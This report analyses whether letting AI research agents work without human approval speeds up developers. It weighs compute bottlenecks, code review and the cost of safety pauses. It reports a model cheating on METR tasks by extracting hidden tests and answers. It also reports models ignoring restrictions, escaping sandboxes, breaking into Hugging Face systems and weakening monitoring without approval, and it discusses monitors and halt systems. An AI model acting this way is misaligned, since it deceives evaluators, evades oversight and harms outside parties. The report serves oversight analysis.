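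The table leaves out the chips needed to run the extra agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that using 10% of the chips to run agents raises labour from 1 to 10, and using 20% raises it to 19. At σ = 0.5, output is 1.65 with 10% of the chips and falls to 1.54 with 20%, because the loss from running fewer experiments outweighs the gain from more labour. At σ = 2, output rises from 4.2 to 6.9. A developer with a low elasticity would therefore reduce its output by running its agents around the clock. An agent waiting for approval uses almost no inference compute, so strict gating leaves more chips for experiments.

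One small test suggests that spending more on agents soon stops helping. Cunningham and colleagues report a METR experiment in which an agent tried to speed up the training of a GPT-2-sized model. Its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending on its own compute and its experiments, while people kept finding improvements at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1%. The agent's results come from a single run, and they don't show whether it was limited by compute or by a lack of ideas.

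### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Its 27 observations each cover one company in one year from 2014 to 2024, and 11 of them are for DeepMind.

They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wanted to do. The basic equation is then:

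ln(K/H) = constant + σ·ln(w/r)

If the average wage rose tenfold relative to the price of compute, companies with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between research compute and labor would use about three times as much research compute per employee. With an elasticity of 2.58, they would use about 380 times as much.

Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over those years, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. The basic equation gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would make labour and compute good substitutes.

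But the companies may have bought more compute because each useful experiment had grown. A test that told researchers something about the best models of 2016 might be much too small to tell them anything about those of 2024. For their second specification, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models:

experiments = x · research compute / training compute

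The factor x accounts for tests run at less than full size. If a test at one-thousandth of full size gives reliable results, x is 1,000. This specification controls for training compute, and the estimated elasticity falls to −0.10. The elasticity cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

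The two results imply very different outcomes for a developer with fast agents. With equal weights on labour and compute, and compute held fixed, ten times the labour would multiply research output by 4.6 if the elasticity is 2.58, but would not change output if the elasticity is zero.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis on parts of the data and with other ways of measuring prices:

| Version | Compute | Near-frontier experiments |
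|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case, which is true of the second column of estimates but not quite of the first. With different compute prices, the elasticity falls to 0.89, which would make labour and compute mild complements. The estimate for 2020 onwards is above 1, but its standard error is about 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1 as well.

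The choice between the specifications isn't obvious either. The data for the first are somewhat better. But if the first were right, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed drastically.

Most of the data are rough. The headcounts include sales and operations staff. DeepMind's accounts cover its wages up to 2023, but OpenAI's cover only 2016 to 2018. Whitfill and Wu filled in the other wages from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They also had to guess which chips each company was using in each year.

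Research compute is the weakest measure. Whitfill and Wu set it at one-third of training compute for every company and year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's other R&D spending that year at more than nine times the cost of final training, so the true ratio could be nearly 30 times higher. The companies may well count many experiments as "training", and Epoch AI doesn't know which ones OpenAI includes.

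An error that stays the same every year would only change the constant in the equation, but the ratio seems to change. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, although the final training of GPT-5 used less compute than that of GPT-4.5. A fixed ratio also means that the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never changes in the data, which is the quantity the second specification is about. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

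Better data on the same companies might not settle the question. Wages, compute prices and model sizes all followed steady trends over the decade, so it is hard to tell from four companies which of these trends caused the rise in compute per employee. Also, none of the four multiplied its labour while its compute stayed the same, as a developer with fast agents would.

Cunningham and colleagues would like developers to give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress, but they recognise that this would be expensive. As a cheaper option, they suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would probably need to be very precise. Under the formula, doubling only the labour raises output by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2, and few managers could tell those apart.

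### Ways around a shortage of chips

People who doubt that compute is a bottleneck point out that researchers rarely test an idea at full size. They try it on a small model, or on several of increasing size, and extrapolate. Suppose a final training run takes a million chip-hours and a test at one-thousandth of that size takes 1,000. With another million chip-hours for experiments, a developer can run 1,000 tests. But if its next training run is ten times as large and the tests have to grow with it, the same million chip-hours are enough for only 100. Extrapolation reduces the compute needed for research at every stage, but developers will still need more as models grow unless agents get better at extrapolating from tests that are smaller and smaller relative to the final run.

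Some findings don't show up in small tests at all. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others, who found that algorithmic efficiency in pre-training had improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Over three years, that would be about 16-fold against 3.4-fold. An extreme version of this pattern is:

capability = min(A, T) · T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, to 1,000, adds nothing until the developer has more compute. If capability worked this way, a developer whose agents found a year's worth of new algorithms in a month could not benefit from most of them until it had more chips.

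Cunningham and colleagues also rightly caution that developers may have found mostly large-scale improvements because they expected more compute each year and looked for ideas that would use it. If their compute stopped growing, they might look for ways to get more out of small runs, as university researchers already do. Nobody knows how much they would find.

Only some improvements found in small tests hold up on large models. The Muon training method worked on both small and large models, but the weak-to-strong method that Anthropic tried on a production model brought no clear gain there. The more ideas agents test at small scale, the more large experiments a developer needs to find out which ones hold up.

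Agents might instead choose better experiments. *TasteVal* found a 2.3-fold gain in efficiency for Claude Opus 5.5, which has the same effect in the formula as 2.3 times as much compute. At σ = 0.5, a developer with ten times the labour would then produce 3.7 times its original output instead of 1.8 times. The point about scale is also a weaker objection to this reply, because choosing well matters most when a developer has enough compute for only a few large runs. However, the evidence is limited because *TasteVal* covered only problems with a clear score. An agent that mistakes noise for a real gain could also waste a full-sized run.

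Developers can also get more work out of the chips they have. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously made several efficiency improvements to the company's model-serving software, and AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources. A faster kernel helps large runs as much as small ones. But as Cunningham and colleagues note, a kernel that already runs at 50% of the chip's maximum speed can at most become twice as fast. If the developer uses the savings to train a larger final model, it will also need larger experiments, so it can run no more of them than before.

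Agents that fix failed jobs quickly may help more, because research chips are often idle. Faster repairs and a larger supply of compute may partly explain why OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026.

In an informal note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who have each worked on these estimates, write that they don't find the evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks overwhelming. But most of these ways around a compute shortage are equally available to both competing developers. A developer that reviews each step can also run small tests, use a good model to choose experiments, and install faster kernels.

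### When extra compute makes up for slower approval

Suppose two developers have the same models and chips. One lets its agents work without approval and gets 10 units of labour from its agents and staff. The other reviews each step and gets 5, because its agents spend so much time waiting for approval. The formula gives how far ahead the first developer would be and how much more experiment compute the second would need to match it.

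| Elasticity (σ) | Lead in research output with equal compute | Extra compute needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 11% |
| 1 | 41% | 100% |
| 2 | 65% | 271% |

If labour and compute are complements, the developer that reviews each step loses little and can make up for it with a few more chips, but if they are good substitutes, it needs almost four times as many chips to make up for the loss.

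A twofold difference in labour may be too large an assumption, since users of Anthropic's auto mode submitted only about 25% more pull requests. At that ratio, with 10 units of labour for the first developer and 8 for the second, the second needs about 3% more compute to match the first at σ = 0.5, 25% more at σ = 1 and 78% more at σ = 2.

Differences of this size between developers are common. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI in compute in 2025. It also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026 was 3.8 times its bill a year earlier. At that rate of growth, a bill rises by 11% in about four weeks and doubles in about six months. A developer that receives a large shipment of chips a month before its rival could, for that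 month, make up for the time it spends on approvals. To stay level, it would have to keep its lead in compute as its rival's supply grew.

A developer with slower approval and less compute would be much worse off. It could skip some experiments by learning what had worked for its rival. MiniMax's larger share of compute for final training is consistent with this, but Z.ai's share isn't, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. Epoch AI doubts that learning from a rival could make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

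The comparison so far assumes that both developers use their chips equally well. But reviewers can save compute by stopping bad experiments. These savings matter most when compute is the main limit on research, which is also when working without approvals gives the smallest advantage. In the example with 10 and 5 units of labour, the developer without approvals loses its whole lead at σ = 0.5 if it wastes 9% of its experiment compute on runs that a reviewer would have stopped. At σ = 1, it would have to waste half to lose its lead.

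A shortage of chips can also keep approval from slowing research, because people can review experiments that are waiting to run. If an experiment has to wait two days for a free cluster, a person can spend two hours reviewing the plan in the meantime without delaying anything. The same review would delay an agent that is still writing the code, or one whose experiment needs only a single idle chip. A developer that is short of compute could therefore require approval only for large experiments and still run almost exactly as many experiments as a rival that requires no approval.

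## Checking what agents produce

Reviewing a plan before an experiment runs can save computing time, but it can't show whether the agent carried the plan out correctly. Suppose an agent writes a filter for training data and reports that it raises a test score by two points. The filter does nothing useful, and the score rose because a bug let some of the test questions into the training data. If the developer adopts the filter, better ones tested later will look worse against the inflated score, and the developer can run twenty more experiments without making progress.

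### Bugs that let the program finish

An agent can often find and fix a crash bug alone, because the program stops, usually with an error message. With a silent bug, the program finishes but gives a wrong result. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) sorts silent bugs in AI software into nine categories and concludes that no universal check can reliably catch them all.

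Silent bugs are hard to notice in training because a model usually still learns something from a slightly wrong calculation. The model comes out a little worse, but nobody knows how good it should have been. *TTrace* (2025) describes 11 such bugs in Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine, two Nvidia packages for training large models on many chips. An automatic checker detected all 11 and found three new bugs in the latest stable releases. Nvidia confirmed the new bugs, so even widely used code contained errors its engineers had missed.

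*torchtest2* (2026) examines 18 published silent training errors and finds that tests of the model could reach only three. The other 15 were mostly in the surrounding code, such as the training loop, the data loader, and the software for communication between chips.

A hidden error can also carry over from one model to the next. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a fault in Anthropic's training that exposed about 8% of the models' written reasoning to the program that scored them. Developers try to avoid this because a model may learn to hide its intentions if its reasoning affects its score. The fault affected Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos before anyone noticed.

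People write silent bugs too. Agents make the problem worse only if they add bugs faster than the developer's checks remove them.

### Cheating and the measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

Agents can also pass a test without doing the task. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test has more than 100 coding tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says they take people between a few minutes and a day. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

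The result depends on how METR counts these attempts. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 50 succeed honestly, 30 pass by cheating and 20 fail (invented numbers). Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, the rate is 50 out of 70, or 71%. For Sol, the three rules gave these time horizons at a 50% success rate:

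| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models, which makes the 270-hour figure hard to believe.

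A developer that counted passed tests without checking how its agents passed them would get the 270-hour figure, and might then leave agents alone with tasks many times longer than they can do. Even the 11.3-hour figure is accurate only if METR caught most of the cheating, since any it missed counts as success. The cheating rate may also depend on how the instructions were worded, so a developer could perhaps reduce cheating by rewording them, without adding any review.

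### What Anthropic's automated reviewer catches

In June 2026, Anthropic described a bottleneck in human code review. It had already formed by March, when code output per engineer had tripled in a year. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* adds that customers had the same problem and skimmed many proposed changes instead of reading them closely.

Anthropic's automated reviewer is a team of agents that search each change for bugs in parallel, try to rule out false alarms and rank the rest by severity. A person still has to approve every change. According to Anthropic, a review takes about 20 minutes on average and costs customers $15 to $25. The share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after Anthropic introduced the system. The agents found problems in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 problems each.

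Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the agents' findings as incorrect. That is a good sign, but a busy engineer may ignore a wrong finding without marking it, and Anthropic published the figure to sell the product. The number of problems found also does not show how many the agents missed.

Anthropic estimates from a retrospective test that if the automated reviewer had read every change to the codebase, it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat website, before they reached users. The engineers had missed all of these bugs, so catching even a third would have been an improvement.

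But every bug in the test had caused an incident that somebody noticed. A bug that makes an experiment report a gain of two points instead of one might never appear on a list of incidents, because there are no users to complain as there are when a chat website breaks. Nobody has published how many bugs of this kind an automated reviewer catches.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug that passed several human and automated reviews, two kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. To save computing costs, engineers meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after an hour away. The code instead deleted it on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less memory of the reasons for its actions. The change took effect on March 26, 2026. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce,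 and Anthropic fixed it on April 10.

Anthropic later reran its automated reviewer on the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also read the related code, while Opus 4.6 did not. Automated review may therefore improve with each new model, as long as the reviewer sees enough of the surrounding code. But this was only one bug, which Anthropic already knew about.

### Evidence from ordinary software development

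Two large studies follow what happens to the extra code once programmers start using AI.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests a month as in early 2025.

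AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same period among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the April 2026 level of use. Two other methods give an average effect of 14% to 18%, though He and colleagues think these understate a gain that grows with use. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

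The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, and AI took over much of the reviewing:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| With an AI review | 19% | 84% |

Late in the study, the company also began to let some changes through with AI review and automatic approval. This is close to what an AI developer with loose review requirements does. The available signs of quality barely moved. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%, so the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%.

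These measures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but He and colleagues acknowledge that the measures miss defects that nobody has reversed, service failures, and code that will be hard to maintain. A high merge rate is also less reassuring if reviewers have become more lenient.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools, and compared how the two developers' output changed. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

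| Measure | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work needed at each stage, such as fitting code together, reviewing it and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so the two are strong complements. If we use that estimate in the earlier formula for labour and compute, with equal weights and human effort fixed, even unlimited AI output would raise a stage's output by only 26%.

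Slow review can't fully explain the pattern, because the largest drop, from 17.3 for lines of code to 3.9 for files, comes before anyone opens a pull request. Agents may write more lines for the same job. Releases are also an imperfect measure of value, since a team can put more into each one. But Demirer and colleagues found no increase in the use of new apps in any of four app marketplaces, even though the number of new apps had grown.

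Like the company that He and colleagues studied, an AI developer pays for large amounts of AI use, handles code through pull requests, and has more code than people can read. Adopting AI raised that company's output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Much of an AI developer's research code is probably recent, so the 44% figure may be the better guide.

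The GitHub study is a weaker match because it leaves out software that companies write only for their own use. Research code also differs from the code in both studies in how errors are found. Programmers reverse a broken feature because a customer or colleague notices it, but a wrong experimental result can look perfectly normal. A flat reversal rate would therefore be much less reassuring at an AI developer. However, a researcher may run a script once and throw it away, without the review that slows a product release. The studies make it likely that checking limits an AI developer's progress too, but their exact multiples shouldn't be applied to AI research.

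### When skipping review pays

Reviewing each change reduces defects but leaves time to merge fewer changes. In a hypothetical example, one team merges 100 changes without review, and 5% are defective. Another team reviews each change and has time to merge only 60, but only 1% are defective. On average, the first team gets 95 good changes and 5 defective ones, while the second gets 59.4 good changes and 0.6 defective ones.

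Let d be the cost of a defect, measured in good changes. It includes the time to find and repair the defect and any experiments it ruins. The two teams make equal progress when:

95 − 5d = 59.4 − 0.6d

This gives d = 35.6/4.4, or about 8.1. The unreviewed team does better only if each defect cancels out fewer than about eight good changes. If each defect cancels out 20, the unreviewed team ends up at −5, which is worse than merging nothing, and the reviewed team ends up at 47.4.

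The break-even point moves a good deal with the assumptions:

| Without human review | With human review | Break-even cost of a defect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 changes, 5% defective | 60 changes, 1% defective | 8.1 good changes |
| 100 changes, 5% defective | 80 changes, 1% defective | 3.8 |
| 100 changes, 10% defective | 60 changes, 1% defective | 3.3 |
| 100 changes, 3.3% defective | 60 changes, 1% defective | 13.6 |

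In the last row, an automated reviewer catches a third of the unreviewed team's defects, which the team then repairs without losing any time. This favours the unreviewed team considerably, although two-thirds of the defects remain. Faster human review, as in the second row, favours the reviewed team, because the time an agent waits for a reviewer determines how many changes that team can finish.

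No developer has published how much harm its defects do, and an average would hide how widely that harm varies. A mistake in a script that draws one chart might cancel a tenth of the benefit of a good change. A mistake in the code that scores every experiment could cancel the benefit of hundreds of good changes, especially if nobody finds it for a month. Skipping review is therefore clearly better for the chart script and clearly worse for the scoring code.

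### Which check suits which task

Tests work best when someone can state exactly what the correct output is. For example, a new kernel should give the same answer as the old one, and a training step spread over many chips should match the same step on one chip, apart from small rounding differences. Running these tests takes almost no human time. However, ordinary tests cover only some possible cases, so a proof like the one Google's experts supplied for AlphaEvolve's FlashAttention code is a much stronger guarantee.

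Even a program that has been proved correct can compare two models on a test that has nothing to do with the developer's goal. Tests can also be too narrow to reveal a problem. In April, Anthropic told Claude Code to keep its answers short, after several weeks of testing had shown no harm. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

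Automated review suits the large volume of ordinary code that has no exact right answer. Many reviewers can run at once, so doubling the number of changes increases the bill for inference compute but needn't create a queue. But an AI reviewer may make the same mistake as the AI that wrote the code. If an agent's code relies on a library shuffling its data by default when it doesn't, another copy of the same model may also get this wrong and approve the code.

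Suppose each of two reviewers misses 30% of bugs. If their misses are independent, together they miss 9%, but if they miss the same bugs, the second reviewer adds nothing. Real models fall between these two cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to give the same wrong answers, more so when they come from the same developer or are individually accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A stronger reviewer might therefore catch more bugs overall but miss more of the ones typical of the model that wrote the code.

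A developer could use another company's model as the reviewer, but few would want to show their research code to a rival's model. An open-weight model run on the developer's own machines would avoid this problem but might be a weaker reviewer.

Studies of peer review give the best available evidence on how well AI checks research conclusions. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people and 5.1% for a person and an AI. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel therefore brings nearly as much variety as adding another person, but a second or third AI reviewer adds less. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct.

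AI reviewers also miss a lot. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 conference papers and asked two open models to review them. The models found 12.1% of the errors, and 22.2% when given a one-sentence instruction to verify the content. Both models are much weaker than those leading developers now use, so the rates are probably out of date, but the effect of a single sentence suggests that developers shouldn't assume an AI reviewer is checking the details. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that in a trial at AAAI, a large AI conference, 49.4% of survey respondents agreed that the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught.

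Human review of a random sample suits large numbers of small experiments where no single mistake matters much. If 5 of 100 changes are defective and a reviewer reads 10, the reviewer has only a 42% chance of reading any of the defective ones. Sampling is therefore a poor way to stop a particular bug. But at 10,000 changes, reading 1,000 would give the defect rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. A developer that has just loosened its approval rules could use such estimates to check whether quality is falling, which counts of merged code don't measure.

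Full human review makes most sense for the few pieces of work that many others depend on, such as the code that scores experiments, the shared data pipeline, and the result used to decide on a large training run. It is worth the delay only if the reviewer reads closely. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about half of all pull requests received a human approval with no comment. If a developer that reviews every step spreads its reviewers that thinly, a rival could finish more work with fewer serious defects by letting agents merge chart scripts unread and giving two engineers a full day to review the scoring code.

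## What loosely supervised agents have cost their developers

A bug in the code that scores experiments can invalidate a month of results, but the rest of the company keeps working. If an agent breaks into another company's computers, its developer may halt whole categories of research until it understands why. OpenAI did this more than once in 2026, and Anthropic also suspended some of its work. Any estimate of what a developer gains from loose supervision has to subtract the time lost to these halts.

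### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The first pause involved an internal model that could pursue one objective through repeated attempts over a long period. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction. OpenAI reports that this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for a way around the restriction. This persistence made the model useful for research but also harder to contain. In one test, it found a method that significantly improved the training of a small language model. It had been told to post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but did not keep to that instruction.

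OpenAI paused internal use of a maths-solving model because it kept escaping its sandbox, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s maths-cracking AI kept escaping its sandbox, so it pulled the plug*. Before restoring access, OpenAI built new tests from the model's failures, trained it to hold on to instructions during long runs, and added a monitor that can freeze a session.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI says the main cause was a research model used only internally. On July 20 OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs depended on, then restored it with many more restrictions. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, on the latest models it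 intended to deploy.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI's largest planned RL run was still on hold when this was published on August 18. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) says the run restarted on August 28. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety.

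On September 20, another research model reached the internet during training because of a configuration error. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that staff received a top-priority alert within 12 minutes and a reviewer acknowledged it three minutes later. The model still continued for nearly two and a half hours before someone stopped it manually. OpenAI gave up training that model and paused the training of its most capable ones.

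The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1, which OpenAI counts as 11 days after the incident. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided to halt training only on September 25, so some of the work may have stopped for closer to six days.

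The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that internal inference with its frontier models also resumed on October 1. The pause had therefore stopped training runs and kept researchers from using some of their strongest research agents. They could presumably still use older models, but they would have lost part of the speed that loose supervision is supposed to provide.

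OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) gives November 17 as the release date of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Customers therefore waited two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for a new Astra model, depending on the intended date in October. The effect on research is less clear, because a developer can keep using a model internally after cancelling its release.

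### Anthropic's suspended work

On August 31, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. It also reassigned engineers, which would have slowed their usual projects even if those projects didn't depend on the paused environments.

Anthropic later delayed the pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it made this decision independently of any security incident. If that is true, the delay came from caution about future models and shouldn't be counted as a loss caused by loosely supervised agents.

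### Where the restricted compute went

OpenAI has published one measurement of how its controls changed its use of chips. On August 7, it found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and it confined the model to more secure environments. OpenAI reports that over the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

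These percentages are enough to work out how the GPUs were divided beforehand. If A is the initial allocation to Astra-class models and B the allocation to other models, then:

0.172·B = 0.85 × 0.592·A

So B was about 2.9 times A, and out of every 100 GPUs, Astra-class models had about 25.

| GPUs allocated to | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
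| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

The total fell by only about 2.3%, but the restriction caused OpenAI a larger loss if work on other models was less valuable to it than the work it replaced on Astra, its best model. Researchers had presumably put those chips on Astra because they thought it was the best use for them. If the replacement work was worth half as much per GPU, OpenAI lost the equivalent of 8.7 GPUs out of 100, and if it was worth nothing, 15.1.

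The replacement work could also have been nearly as good, since an idea that improves training on a smaller model may carry over to Astra. OpenAI mentions only anecdotal reports of researchers finding other uses for the compute, so the value could be anywhere in this range.

The data cover only some RL workloads, and they begin after the worst disruption. Astra-class use had already dropped sharply after July 20, and most Astra-class experiments between then and August 6 tested the new safeguards. The 85% figure therefore doesn't apply to the July shutdown, when OpenAI restricted many models at once and researchers had fewer places to move their work. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that the figures come from a company that wanted its restriction to work.

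A restriction on one model probably slows research much less than a general halt of the same length. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per person in August, which is consistent with this.

### Costs that continue after a pause

OpenAI restarted its research with more controls, some of which use compute continuously. Its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers, though OpenAI says the overhead varies substantially between workloads. A developer with a fixed number of chips for agents could run about 17% fewer agents if it monitored all of them at this rate (1/1.2 = 0.83). If agents used only a tenth of its research chips, monitoring them would take the equivalent of 2% of the total.

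OpenAI also has teams of agents attack its research environments to find weaknesses before a model in training does. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* describes the compute used for this as vast, and ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI has reserved more to continue the work.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models on a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that cutting data centres off from the internet would be worthwhile for a company acting alone. In InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), he argues that research teams would practically have to move into the data centres. But according to Clubic, OpenAI's researchers still run experiments remotely, and only the models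 lose access. OpenAI had to build and index the offline web, but researchers don't have to approve each page a model opens.

Another new system addresses the long delay in September. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI can now halt any research job within 35 seconds of deciding to. A monitoring model can also trigger the halt, so the job doesn't have to keep running while people discuss an alert. If the system fails, it blocks all requests to frontier research models until it recovers, so a failure can also stop research.

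### How much a stoppage takes from a speed advantage

Suppose a developer with loose gating works 20% faster than a strictly gated rival, but an incident stops its research for two weeks out of 26. Over the 26 weeks it produces 1.20 × 24/26, or about 1.11, times as much as the rival, so its advantage falls from 20% to about 11%.

More generally, if a is the speed advantage and s is the length of the stop in weeks:

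remaining advantage = (1 + a) × (1 − s/26) − 1

| Advantage without a stop | After a two-week stop | Stop that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −3.1% | 1.2 weeks |
| 9% | 0.6% | 2.1 weeks |
| 20% | 10.8% | 4.3 weeks |
| 38% | 27.4% | 7.2 weeks |

The 9% row matches the earlier example in which compute was the main limit and one developer had twice the other's labour. A two-week stop would cancel nearly all of that developer's lead. The 38% row matches the 20-step job with a training run, where the developer with loose gating would keep most of its gain.

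OpenAI's two-week RL pause and its 11-day September pause add up to 25 days, or 13.6% of the second half of 2026. Much of the research continued on those days. If half of it did (an invented share), a 20% advantage would have shrunk to about 12%, and if all of it had stopped, to about 4%. These figures leave out the lasting burden of monitoring and the time engineers spent moving their work to more secure systems.

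The calculation also assumes that the strictly gated rival has no incidents. If the rival lost one week to an incident while the faster developer lost two, the advantage would be 15% instead of 11%. A fair estimate should subtract only the extra time a developer loses because of looser gating, which depends on what caused the incidents.

### Faulty environments and missing approval

| Incident | Setting | Main fault |
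|---|---|---|
| Long-running internal model | Internal use and tests | Weak containment, and no monitor following the whole session |
| Hugging Face, July | Cybersecurity tests | Test environment failed to contain the agents |
| Federal websites, summer | Searches of live websites | Agents acted beyond their instructions without approval |
| Internet access, September | Training run | Configuration error, then a slow stop |
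| Weakened monitoring, October | Ordinary coding tasks | No approval before agents changed safeguards |

The two incidents behind OpenAI's longest known pauses both came from faulty environments. Stricter approval of research agents' work might not have prevented either one. Even if a person approves every change that a developer's coding agents make, the developer may still run automated tests and RL in environments with the same faults, and models take far more actions there than anyone could approve.

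Tests by outside organisations have also gone wrong. OpenAI describes two cases in which its models reached the public internet during cybersecurity evaluations. Irregular, a testing company, had intended its test to be isolated, so better isolation would have helped. The UK government's AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access so that the agents could look for their own tools, but its test needed clearer limits on what they could do online.

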